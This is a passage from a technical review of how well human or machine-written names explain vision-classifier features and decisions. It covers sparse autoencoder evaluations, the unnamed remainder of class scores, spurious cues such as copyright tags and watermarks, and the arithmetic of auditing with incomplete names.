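A good feature can score low if the captions don't mention what it responds to or if the language model is poor at predicting numbers. The scores do depend on the captions, since the average score on one combination fell from 0.35 to about zero when the researchers shuffled them.

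The researchers also compared the automatic test with people. Twenty-one participants described two features and then used a three-point scale to predict the activation on every patch of ten new images per feature. The researchers excluded five participants whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, leaving 16.

| Feature | Gemma's score | People's average score |
|---|---|---|
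| "branches" | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| "water" | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Most of the 16 people recognised the branches and the water, and Gemma predicted the activations better than they did. Gemma's scores and people's scores correlated at 0.62 across 14 images, which Chiaburu and colleagues take as evidence that the automatic test agrees with human judgment. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

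The two features were also unusually easy. Features from the same autoencoder averaged 0.35 in the main experiment, on a finer scale. The study suggests that the automatic test works for features with obvious names, but nobody has compared it with people on obscure features, where a wrong name is more likely. Even with these two easy features, almost a quarter of the original participants had no usable name for either.

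Finally, Chiaburu and colleagues asked whether measures that take less work could replace the test. They compared seven measures over the 27 combinations, including the quality of the reconstruction, the number of active features and the monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a feature resemble each other. Only three of the 21 pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of these correlations were the opposite of what was expected. For instance, the autoencoders with the fewest active features tended to contain near-duplicates, although they should have had the most distinct features. The autointerpretability score had no strong correlation with any other measure.

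The 27 combinations involve only three autoencoder designs, so some of these correlations may reflect differences between the designs. Even so, an analyst can't assume that a dictionary that scores well on one measure has good names.

### Testing names on edited photographs

Human labels provide a more direct check. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoder features with the labels in two image collections, one of birds labelled with 312 attributes and one of everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. They treated each feature as either on or off for an image and looked for the feature that best matched each label.

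The F1 score measures the match by balancing two proportions. Suppose a feature is on for 100 images, 60 of which contain a giraffe, and the collection has 80 giraffe images. Then 60% of the images that turn the feature on contain a giraffe, and the feature is on for 75% of the giraffe images. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67.

An autoencoder may also split a concept across features, for example with one for grazing horses and another for horses with riders. Klotz and colleagues therefore tried groups of up to three features, counting the concept as present if any feature in the group was on. The groups consistently matched the labels better than single features. This complicates giving each feature its own name, because "horse" would describe the group but no single feature in it.

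A feature can match a label without responding to the object the label names. In one dictionary of 2,048 features, the best match for "sports ball" was a feature for which the four images that activated it most strongly all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. The feature seems to respond to tennis in general, so "sports ball" would be a natural but wrong name for it.

To catch such mistakes, the researchers used an image editor to make pairs of photographs that differ in one respect. The editor changed an attribute of a bird, such as turning a plain breast spotted, or removed an object from a scene. After checks by a program and by people, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained. For scenes, the score is the drop in the share of photographs in which the matched features are on. If the "umbrella" features are on in 80 of 100 original photographs and in 30 after the editor has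 removed the umbrellas, the score is 0.5. For birds, the score also adds the rise in that share for the new attribute's features.

Klotz and colleagues tested their own measures and three existing ones on an untrained autoencoder, whose features should be meaningless. The edited-photograph score fell almost to zero, and the match with labels was also clearly lower. The monosemanticity score hardly changed, and another measure was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. This may explain part of the disagreement that Chiaburu and colleagues found, since there is little reason to expect a measure that doesn't distinguish trained from untrained autoencoders to agree with a test of names.

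Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better, but beyond a certain size their features tended to respond less reliably to the edits. For one common design on the bird photographs, the match kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the edited-photograph score peaked early and then fell sharply. More features give more chances of a coincidental match. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size and tested none with more than 4,096 features. The other three studies used 8,192 or 12,288 features. The best size may be larger for some of their autoencoders, which learned from different networks or from far more images, but nobody has shown this.

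The researchers also checked whether an edit disturbed features that matched other labels. In the scenes, an edit switched the features for an untouched object on or off 12% of the time. In the bird images, editing one attribute, such as the breast pattern, switched the features for an unrelated attribute 21% of the time. Klotz and colleagues call these rates low, but they seem rather high for an analyst who wants to treat the names as separate pieces of evidence. Imperfect edits may account for some of the switching.

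Labels can also be inaccurate. The features that matched "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds in general, including some that were orange only underneath. In another case, the features correctly picked out a bird with a striped breast, but the label was wrong.

An analyst can check a single name by editing photographs, without a large labelled collection. Removing the ball from a few tennis photographs would be enough to test the "sports ball" feature. If the feature stays active when only the court and the players remain, the name is wrong.

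## What the unnamed part of a decision contains

Even when every name is correct, part of the class score usually comes from unnamed activations. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues believe that most of these activations are weak, which would make the unnamed part harmless for most photographs. Defenders of completeness want a measurement before they accept that. Whether the unnamed part is harmless for a particular photograph depends on what it contains and which class it favours.

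### When the remainder decides the class

The choice between two classes depends on the difference between their scores. Suppose a classifier gives one photograph the following scores, with all biases at zero.

| Class | Named evidence | Unnamed evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| B | 6.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| A minus B | −0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The classifier picks A by 3.0 points. The named evidence alone favours B by 0.5, so the unnamed 40% of A's score decided the classification. Someone who saw only the explanation for A, with 60% of the score named, would probably conclude that the named concepts explain the choice.

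The bottom row contains a general test. Each score, S, is the sum of a named part, N, and an unnamed part, U. Subtracting one class's score from the other's gives:

S_A − S_B = (N_A − N_B) + (U_A − U_B)

If the model chose A, the left side is positive. If the named difference is also positive, the named concepts alone would have ranked A above B. If it is zero or negative, A ranked above B only because of the remainder. With more than two classes, the analyst has to compare A with every other class, because A might have more named evidence than B but less than the third-ranked class.

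The size of the unnamed remainder doesn't determine how much it affects the decision. Suppose A still has 6.0 named and 4.0 unnamed, but B's 7.0 consists of 3.0 named and 4.0 unnamed. A's remainder is still 40%, but the two unnamed parts now cancel, so the named parts account for A's whole lead. In a close decision, even a small remainder can matter. If A has 9.5 named and 0.5 unnamed, only 5% of its score is unnamed. But if B has 9.7 named and 0.1 unnamed, A wins by 0.2 even though the named parts favour B by 0.2.

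The test requires the same list of named concepts for both classes. If "wall" is named in the explanation for "living room" but left in the residual for "bedroom", the named part of the difference would include the wall as evidence for the living room, even though both classes share that evidence. This could happen with the method of Zhou and colleagues, which chooses concepts for each class separately. Applying the method to the difference between the two classes' weights would avoid the problem. Biases should appear as a separate term, since they are the same for every photograph.

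Even when a decision passes the test, its unnamed part may contain a spurious cue that happened to agree with the named concepts on this photograph and will outweigh them on another.

### What goes unnamed

Weak responses can matter when there are many of them. For each of eight of the clearer features in the aircraft classifier, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most. Setting the feature to zero everywhere in the picture lowered the correct class's score by 0.098 on average and never changed the predicted class. Blurring the three-by-three block of patches around the same spot lowered the score by 4.5 and changed 22% of the predictions. Blurring a block elsewhere in the picture changed 4.5% of them.

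Blurring removes everything the network detects in that area and may also disrupt its processing in other ways, so the two interventions aren't equivalent. Still, the gap suggests that the classifier's evidence is spread over many features. If so, an analyst can safely ignore one weak unnamed feature but not a hundred.

Backgrounds and borders are another source of unnamed evidence. In the bird study, maps that highlighted the edge of the picture had looked like noise. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network that did use the edge as evidence. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the extra space by repeating the pixels at the border. In photographs of aeroplanes, this mostly produced plain blue bands, which the network learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane.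 Changing the padding strongly affected its output.

Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. They noticed it only after a program grouped the heat maps by similarity, a method they call SpRAy. An annotator who dismissed such a heat map as noise would have missed the fault.

A highlighted background patch may also have little to do with the scenery. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite earlier research that found vision transformers reuse background patches for internal computation. A map that highlights empty sky could therefore mark a place where the network stores an intermediate result, and "sky" would then be the wrong name.

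Some cues are meaningful but too rare to form a group. The bird study kept only groups of at least three images and had at most 60 photographs per species. If a cue occurs independently in 1% of photographs, the chance of finding it at least three times among 60 is about 2%. For a cue in 5% of photographs, the chance is 58%. An analyst would need roughly 630 photographs, about ten times as many, for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer cue at least three times. Larger collections would therefore let analysts name some of the missing cues, as Hamidi-Haines and colleagues hoped.

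Other cues have no everyday word. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) studies sparse autoencoder features in two recent vision networks, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and reports that many are hard for people to describe. Two features can respond to the same part of nearly the same pictures, although one depends on whether a pattern is present and the other on how dense it is. A heat map can't distinguish them, and a short name such as "speckles" would fit both.

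The researchers measured how much a description conveys by giving GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, some information about a feature and two similar photographs. The model had to pick the photograph that activated the feature more, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the range of results across the two networks and, for birds, two collections of photographs.

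| Information about the feature | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Description in words | 59–63% | 71–74% |
| Images that activate it strongly | 61–66% | 72–75% |
| Images that activate it strongly and weakly | 68–73% | 74–77% |
| The same images, plus edited reconstructions | 69–75% | 74–76% |

Gu and colleagues made the reconstructions by strengthening or weakening a feature and turning the altered activations back into a picture, which shows what the feature changes. Words worked much better on ImageNet's wide range of classes than on birds, where the features capture finer distinctions. The same language model had written the descriptions after looking at the strongly activating images, so some of the shortfall may reflect poor descriptions. The experiment also doesn't show how well people would do.

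### The horse tag and the carton watermark

The remainder can also contain spurious cues. These may have ordinary names that were left out only because nobody expected the cues. The two best-documented examples come from older classifiers.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared their neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises hand-designed measurements of small image patches. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%. Heat maps showed that the network relied on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier often relied on a copyright tag at the bottom of the picture.

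About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers removed the tag from one photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". The neural network's output hardly changed when they removed the tag. The photographs came from a widely used test collection, and nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade.

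Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts* traces the term to a horse that seemed to understand human language but relied on its questioners' facial expressions.

SpRAy sorted the heat maps for "horse" into four groups. One showed horses and riders, one showed hurdles and other riding equipment, and two showed the tag, one for portrait images and one for landscape images. An analyst who had prepared a vocabulary of horse parts and riding equipment could have named the evidence in the first two groups but not the tag.

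In the second example, VGG16 treated watermarks in Chinese characters as evidence for the class "carton", as earlier research had found. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, used this known cue to test whether dividing up the evidence would expose it without names or concept labels.

Their method rotates the activations of a middle layer into new directions and divides these into groups, called subspaces. It chooses the rotation so that the subspaces capture distinct sources of evidence for the class. Each subspace contributes:

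contribution of subspace k = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *c* describes how the class score responds to each of them, and *Uₖ* selects the directions in subspace *k*. The contributions add up, at least approximately, to the class score. Rotating the activations loses no information, so the original classifier's decisions stay the same.

Chormai and colleagues used four subspaces and looked at a heat map for each. The fourth clearly highlighted the watermark in photographs where it was prominent. Given a random pair of photographs, one with the watermark effect and one without, the fourth subspace ranked them correctly 91% of the time, compared with 84% for the best SpRAy group.

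They then discounted this evidence by subtracting the above-average part of the fourth subspace's contribution from the "carton" score. They left the rest because the subspace also contained some evidence unrelated to the watermark. They tested this on photographs of cartons and four similar classes, such as crates and envelopes, with watermarks added to a quarter of the photographs that didn't show cartons. The original classifier's accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Discounting the subspace recovered 3.6 points, and retraining the last layer on watermarked examples recovered 4.8.

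So an analyst may be able to find and reduce the effect of a spurious cue without a complete set of names, by separating the unnamed remainder into recognisable pieces. But Chormai and colleagues knew which cue to look for, and a subtler cue might have been spread over several subspaces.

It is unclear how common such cues are in current networks, and two studies from 2026 were poorly suited to finding them. Gu and colleagues excluded features with more than 20% of their activation on the background, and Sharma cropped every photograph to the aircraft. These choices made sense for studying birds and aircraft, but they would remove many watermarks, borders and bodies of water.

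### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

Sparse autoencoders add another kind of unnamed evidence. Their features rebuild a network's activations only approximately, and the part they miss still affects the original class score. Leaving biases aside, the difference between two scores then has three parts:

lead of A over B = lead from named features + lead from unnamed features + lead from reconstruction error

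Naming more features reduces the second part but not the third. Gu and colleagues keep this error out of their edited pictures by starting from the original activations and adding only the change due to one feature.

Researchers often report the share of variation in the activations that an autoencoder preserves, which was 99.8% in Sharma's study. Delisle and Tan show that this share can be high even when the error is large. In some networks, most of the variation lies along a single direction, which the autoencoder reproduces almost perfectly. The overall share is then a poor measure of how well it reproduces the other directions.

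In one version of a vision transformer, the main direction held 75.7% of the variation. The autoencoder missed 34.9% of the variation in the other directions but only 8.5% of the total, because those directions held just 24.3% of it. In another version, the main direction held only 4.0% of the variation, and the autoencoder missed 44.1% of the variation in the other directions and 42.8% of the total.

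Sharma doesn't report this breakdown for the aircraft classifier. If one direction held 99% of the variation there, an autoencoder that preserved 99.8% of the total could still lose about a fifth of the rest.

Kůr and colleagues' bound is usually too loose to show whether the missing variation affects the classification. A more direct check is to run the classifier on the reconstructed activations and count how many classifications change. Sharma ran the classifier this way as a baseline but reports only the additional effect of suppressing features, so the accuracy lost to the reconstruction itself remains unknown.

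*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) provides indirect evidence that the loss can be substantial. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise ImageNet classes from autoencoder features. For very sparse autoencoders, these classifiers were more accurate when the researchers skipped the activation function, which switches most features off. The activation function apparently discards information about the class. But the new classifiers can adapt to the features they are trained on, so their accuracy doesn't show how the original classifier would perform on a reconstruction.

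Even a published accuracy figure would give only a minimum for the number of changed answers, since new mistakes and corrections can cancel out.

Retraining the autoencoder can also change what counts as unnamed. Delisle and Tan trained a vision autoencoder three times from different random starting points. On average, only 29% of the features from one run had a close match in another. An analyst who retrained the autoencoder might have to name most of its features again, and a cue that had its own feature in the first run might be spread over several unnamed features in the second.

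### How often the remainder decides

For ordinary classifiers whose features people have named, nobody seems to have measured how often the unnamed part decides the class across a whole test set. The bird study can't provide this figure because its annotators saw only evidence for the correct species.

In the bottleneck models of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, adding the residual must have changed at least 16% of the answers on CIFAR-100. This is the closest figure for how often the unnamed part changes an answer, but they trained the residual specifically to supply what the concepts missed, so the figure may not apply to features that people left unnamed.

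*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) defines a suitable measure for models with such a residual, or sidechannel. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same without the sidechannel. The equivalent for an ordinary classifier would be to delete the unnamed part of every class score and count how often the predicted class stays the same. For the photograph in the first table, it would change from A to B.

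The measurement doesn't require a huge test set. If the images are independent and resemble those the classifier will meet in use, the chance that a score measured on *n* images is wrong by at least ε is no more than:

2 × e^(−2nε²)

With 738 images, there is at most a 5% chance that the estimated rate is off by five percentage points or more. Estimating the rate separately for each class with the same accuracy would take about that many images per class. This would be worth doing because the overall rate could be low even if one class nearly always depends on the remainder.

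Naming the evidence for rival classes takes the most work. The three species of tern in the bird study would be a good place to start. Annotators could name the evidence for all three on the same photographs, and the researchers could then check how often they can predict the classifier's choice of tern from the names alone.

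## What incomplete names allow in debugging and auditing

Incomplete names are better for finding a fault than for ruling one out, and a few simple calculations show how much better.

### The chance of seeing a fault once

Suppose a duck classifier counts water as evidence in 5% of photographs, and an analyst reads the named explanations of 60. If people name the water 70% of the time when it is a significant activation, each explanation has a 3.5% chance of containing the word (0.05 × 0.70). The chance that at least one of the 60 contains it is:

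1 − (1 − 0.035)⁶⁰ = 88%

| How often people name the cue when it occurs | Chance of seeing the name in 60 photographs | Photographs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 88% | 85 |
| 10% of the time | 26% | 598 |
| never | 0% | no number is enough |

Even perfect naming would raise the 88% only to 95%, because the cue might not occur in any of the 60 photographs. Naming every occurrence therefore adds little when people usually recognise a cue, and the main concern is cues that people rarely or never recognise.

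The calculation assumes that the photographs, and the attempts to name the cue, are independent of one another. The bird study gives a reason to doubt this, because most often either all five annotators named a map or none did. In the extreme case, people would always name seven cues out of ten and never name the other three. The average naming rate would still be 70%, but the chance of finding a randomly chosen cue would fall to 67%, and more photographs could not raise it above 70%.

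With 70% naming, deleting groups with fewer than three images, as the bird study did, would lower the chance of finding the water from 88% to 35%. Someone looking for faults should therefore keep the small groups.

### Faults that nobody suspects

A name helps only if the analyst realises that it points to a fault. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people notice faults without being warned about them. The researchers made faulty classifiers by adding a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To confirm that a classifier relied on its cue, they added the cue to images it had put in other classes. They counted the classifier as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10%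 did, whichever cue was added.

In the user study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Not warned, normal classifier | Not warned, faulty classifier | Warned, normal classifier | Warned, faulty classifier |
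|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants clearly rejected the faulty classifiers only when they had been warned and saw TCAV scores. The medians are slightly more encouraging. Unwarned participants who saw heat maps or TCAV scores gave faulty classifiers a median rating of 3, a point lower than normal ones, while those who saw only predictions rated both the same. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but a rating in the middle of the scale probably wouldn't stop anyone from using the classifier.

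TCAV's success with warned participants depends on the cue being on the list of concepts. In a separate test on hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues compared the scores of ordinary medical concepts between normal and faulty classifiers and found no statistically significant difference. A test on so few concepts could miss a small effect, but the result suggests that a classifier's use of an unlisted cue does not noticeably change the other scores. An explanation that states its remainder might do better, because the cue would increase it, but the study did not include one.

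The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it. Heat maps often highlighted the hospital tag even when the classifier ignored it, so an annotator who named such a map "tag" would report a fault that did not exist.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, suggesting in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a common way to score different kinds of explanation on this ability. A good score would not show whether people notice what an explanation contains. Someone who sees nothing wrong with water behind one duck is unlikely to object after seeing more examples of it.

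### Judging evidence without naming it

An analyst may be able to tell that a feature is suspicious without having a word for it. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a feature responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. A feature counted as "core" if most workers chose the main object, and "spurious" otherwise.

The researchers used a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, because earlier research had found the features of such networks easier to interpret. Its last hidden layer has 2,048 features. For each class, they multiplied every feature's average strength by its weight and kept the five with the largest products. For each feature, workers saw the five images that activated it most, heat maps of those images, and copies altered to strengthen the feature. They also saw a definition and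 pictures of the class.

Five workers judged each feature. Across 232 ImageNet classes, they marked 160 of the 1,160 features as spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extends the work to all 1,000 classes and reports 630 spurious features out of 5,000, across 357 classes.

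The judgements mostly held for images the workers had not yet seen. For each spurious feature, Singla and Feizi collected the 65 images of a class that activated it most. They asked workers to compare the heat maps for the five images with the strongest activation and the five with the weakest. For 152 of the 160 features, most workers said both sets showed the same thing. In the larger study, the rates were 87% for spurious features and 96% for core ones.

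The duck classifier that relies on water has a real counterpart in a standard ResNet-50, which recognised 95.4% of photographs of drakes. Adding noise to the regions of any spurious feature, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding noise to the regions of any core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. The workers had judged the features of a different network, so the noise test was needed to show that ResNet-50 had the same fault.

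The annotators in the bird study could probably have said whether many of the maps they left unnamed highlighted the bird or the background. For example, they could label a map that highlights the edge of the picture "background" without identifying the specific feature. If people can name a cue only 10% of the time but can tell that it lies outside the bird 90% of the time, asking for its location instead of its name raises the chance of catching it at least once in 60 photographs from 26% to 94%.

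Singla and Feizi acknowledge that the method may miss cues such as gender or race, which a heat map cannot locate. They also found more spurious features among the fourth and fifth most important than among the top three, so checking only five per class probably misses some. Ranking features by their average contribution also makes rare cues easy to miss. A feature that adds 10 points to the class score in 1% of photographs contributes only 0.1 on average, and would be unlikely to make the top five.

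### Repairing a fault after someone names it

Once an analyst has named a fault, removing it can be harder than finding it. Enouen and Galhotra had six computer science graduate students mark spurious concepts in two kinds of bottleneck model, one that used image patches as concepts and one that used words and phrases. Each student worked on both kinds of model for two tasks, telling waterbirds from landbirds and telling cats from dogs. In the training data, the background usually matched the class, with waterbirds on water and cats indoors.

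The table gives accuracy for the group on which each model did worst, such as waterbirds on land.

| Concepts and task | Original model | Marked concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | Removed, then CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Patches, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Words, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
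| Words, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Removing concepts improved the patch models slightly but made both word models worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the word models, with only 10 to 30 concepts, had relied on the background instead of other useful evidence, and so had little to classify with once it was removed. With ordinary retraining, reliance on the background returned through other concepts. After backgrounds such as "beach" and "forest" were removed, the bird model used "water" and "bamboo" instead.

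CBDebug, the paper's own method, uses the scores of the removed concepts to estimate which training images contain them. It gives more weight to images that break the usual pattern, such as a waterbird on land. It also mixes pictures of the removed concepts into images that follow the pattern, which makes the background a poor guide to the class. CBDebug gave the best result in all four rows, although the results for words and birds varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The method can work only with concepts that people mark, so a cue without a usable concept would remain.

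Names did not make the students agree more about which concepts to remove. Agreement was 98% and 82% for the patch models but 51% and 45% for the word models. Enouen and Galhotra don't define their measure of agreement, and the patch models had many more concepts, so the figures may not be comparable. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people need words to recognise a fault.

The students also knew there were faults to find. Their instructions described a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, and the researchers had deliberately included spurious candidates among the words. The students were therefore in much the same position as the warned participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues.

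### Starting from the mistakes

Another way to find an unsuspected fault is to look for patterns in what a classifier gets wrong. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, do this for bottleneck models in three steps:

1. Find the concepts whose correction would most change the predicted class on misclassified images.
2. Group the misclassified images by their scores for these concepts, so that each group shares a pattern of right and wrong concept predictions.
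3. Describe each group by the concepts that do most to determine which images belong to it.

The researchers tested the method on four datasets with known groups of errors, such as landbirds on water. For each known group, they took the discovered group that matched it best and checked how many of the discovered group's ten most typical images belonged to the known group. For models with jointly trained halves, between 83% and 100% did, compared with 50% to 86% for the best rival method on each dataset.

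Some of the errors had more than one cause. In one group, the model had mistaken landbirds for waterbirds, often when there was a lake behind them. But it classified about 80% of all landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone didn't explain these mistakes. The model had also wrongly predicted that the birds were medium-sized, and 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. An analyst who saw only "lake" would have found a real fault but missed part of the cause.

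In other groups, every important concept prediction was correct. The model for recognising men and women in celebrity photographs misclassified blond men, probably because few men in the training data had blond hair. Adding photographs of blond men to the training data might fix this kind of error, but naming more concepts wouldn't.

The test provides little evidence about faults outside the vocabulary, because the list of concepts included the relevant cue in all four datasets. For the birds, the researchers had added the backgrounds to a standard list of bird parts. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs complete and accurate concept labels, which an analyst with incomplete names doesn't have.

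Starting from mistakes also misses any spurious cue that leads to the right answer. If every duck in the test photographs is on water and no other animal or object is, a classifier that recognises ducks by the water makes no mistakes. The repair method of Xiong and colleagues has the same limitation because it starts from wrong answers. For this reason, Singla and Feizi ranked features by their contribution to the class. An analyst would do well to check both the mistakes and the most important features for each class.

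### How often a forbidden cue occurs

An auditor has to estimate how common a fault is, and each unnamed significant activation makes that estimate less certain. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often an X-ray classifier counts the hospital tag as evidence, and analysts have named features in 200 X-rays. In 90 of the X-rays, every significant activation has a name, and 6 of those 90 have an activation named "tag". The other 110 each have at least one unnamed significant activation, and 14 of those 110 have an activation named "tag".

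If every name is right, the tag is a significant activation in at least 6 + 14 = 20 X-rays. It could also be one of the unnamed activations in the 96 unfinished X-rays where nobody has named it. The two extremes are:

lowest possible rate = (6 + 14) / 200 = 10%

highest possible rate = (6 + 110) / 200 = 58%

The names give no reason to favour one end of this range over the other. Statisticians use the same reasoning for surveys in which some people don't answer. The range spans 48 percentage points because 96 of the 200 X-rays have a blank but no "tag". Each of these X-rays that the analysts finish narrows the range by half a point, whatever they find.

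| Of the 96 X-rays, analysts finish | They find the tag in | Possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | not applicable | 10% to 58% |
| 50 | 5 | 12.5% to 35.5% |
| 86 | 9 | 14.5% to 19.5% |
| all 96 | 10 | 15% |

Finishing the 14 X-rays that have both a blank and the name "tag" would raise the complete coverage but wouldn't narrow this range. An auditor with a specific question should therefore choose which X-rays to finish first based on that question.

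Sometimes ruling out the tag is enough, even without finding a name. If the tag is always in a corner and the map is reliable, an unnamed concept whose map lies entirely on the knee can't be the tag. If this rules out the tag for every blank in 60 of the 96 X-rays, the highest possible rate falls from 58% to 28%.

The named share can help if the auditor objects only to heavy reliance on the tag, say when the tag supplies more than 20% of the positive evidence. An X-ray whose unnamed features supply less than 20% in total then can't be a hidden case. If 40 of the 96 X-rays meet this condition, the highest possible rate of heavy reliance is 38%. Fully named X-rays are never hidden cases by this standard, because the 90% rule leaves at most 10% of their positive evidence unnamed.

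Wrong names widen the range again. If the analysts could be wrong about the tag in up to 10 X-rays, the possible rate runs from 5% to 63%. The 200 X-rays are also only a sample of the ones the hospital will process, so even if every name is right, ordinary sampling error extends the original range to about 6% to 65%.

### Why the fully named images mislead

Using only the 90 finished X-rays would underestimate the rate. They contain 6 cases, or 6.7%, which would predict about 13 cases among all 200 X-rays, but the analysts have already found 20. In the unfinished group, the known rate is 14 out of 110, or 12.7%, before anyone has examined the blanks.

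Images with fewer significant activations are easier to name fully, so the fully named images aren't a random sample. A spurious cue often appears alongside the usual evidence, which gives the image more activations to name and makes it less likely to be fully named.

A cue that nobody can name is the worst case. If it is a significant activation in 40 of the 200 X-rays, all 40 are in the unfinished group, so its rate among the fully named X-rays is zero, just as it would be if the cue never occurred. The fully named images therefore provide no evidence about such a cue, however many there are.

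If the auditor already knows which cue to look for, it is better to test it directly. Editing the tag out of the X-rays that contain it would show how many predictions change, and adding it to others would repeat the check that Adebayo and colleagues used to confirm that their classifiers were faulty. Neither test requires naming a feature. Names are more useful earlier, when the auditor is still deciding which cues to test.

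### Searching a network for forbidden concepts

An auditor can also examine the units of a network instead of its decisions on individual images. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, make a network's units searchable by text. For each unit, they collect the images that activate it most and crop them to the relevant part. CLIP turns each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the unit. On ImageNet, 30 crops per unit were enough for a stable average.

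CLIP can also turn a phrase such as "hospital tag" into a list of numbers, so a user can search for the unit whose list is most similar to the phrase's. To label the units, the user supplies a set of possible labels, and each unit gets the most similar one, or no label if the similarity is below a threshold.

For an audit, the user supplies one list of concepts the classifier should use and another of concepts it shouldn't. In the melanoma example, the valid concepts come from the ABCDE rule that doctors use to assess moles. SemanticLens compares each unit with both lists and labels it valid, spurious or unexpected. Separate relevance scores estimate how much each unit contributed to a given prediction.

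The "unexpected" category improves on audits that test only a fixed list of concepts. Dreyer and colleagues criticise TCAV for leaving the rest of the model unexamined, where other spurious concepts could remain. SemanticLens lists the units that match neither set of concepts, and an auditor can look at their example images. Adding up the relevance of these units for a prediction would also give a rough measure of how much of the prediction remains unexplained.

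The number of unlabelled units depends on the threshold as well as the network. Lowering the threshold leaves fewer units unlabelled but gives more units a label that doesn't fit. A unit that responds to two different things is also hard to label, because the average of its crops may resemble neither. Someone still has to write the two lists and decide what the unexpected units mean, although Dreyer and colleagues say the method works without human input.

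A search that finds no tag unit is hard to interpret. The classifier may have no such unit, the evidence may be spread over several units, or CLIP may not recognise a hospital tag in a small crop. The auditor could test the search by training a copy of the classifier that definitely relies on the tag, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and running the same search on it. If the search also misses the tag there, its failure to find a tag unit in the original is not evidence that the original lacks one.

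### Holding explanations to the standards of a test

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that explanations could become part of how people evaluate models, alongside accuracy. They hold that a claim about a model must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a test could prove it wrong, and reproducible if others find the same mechanism, including on somewhat different data. It is predictive if people can use it to predict how the model will behave on new inputs.

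They rate four families of methods against these conditions, and none meets all three.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention maps | no | no | no |
| Probes (simple classifiers trained on a network's activations) | maybe | yes | maybe |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements in a position paper, not experimental results, and most of their examples involve language models. The conditions still apply well to named visual concepts. For example, "the classifier recognises mallards by the eye" is too vague to test, but a few edited photographs could refute the claim that covering the eye will lower the mallard score by about 6 points.

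Lee and colleagues illustrate why the data for such a test matters with a hypothetical translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit that responds to doctors can't be distinguished from one that responds to men until someone tries a sentence about a female doctor. Similarly, photographs of ducks on land help show whether a feature named "duck" responds to ducks or to water.

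An incomplete explanation can meet all three conditions if its claims cover only the named evidence, because the part left unnamed makes no prediction that a test could refute.

### What to tell an auditor

A report should let an auditor easily calculate the range of possible faults. For the 200 X-rays, it might contain the following entries, some with figures invented for illustration.

| Information | Example |
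|---|---|
| Partial coverage | 184 X-rays (92%) have at least one named significant activation |
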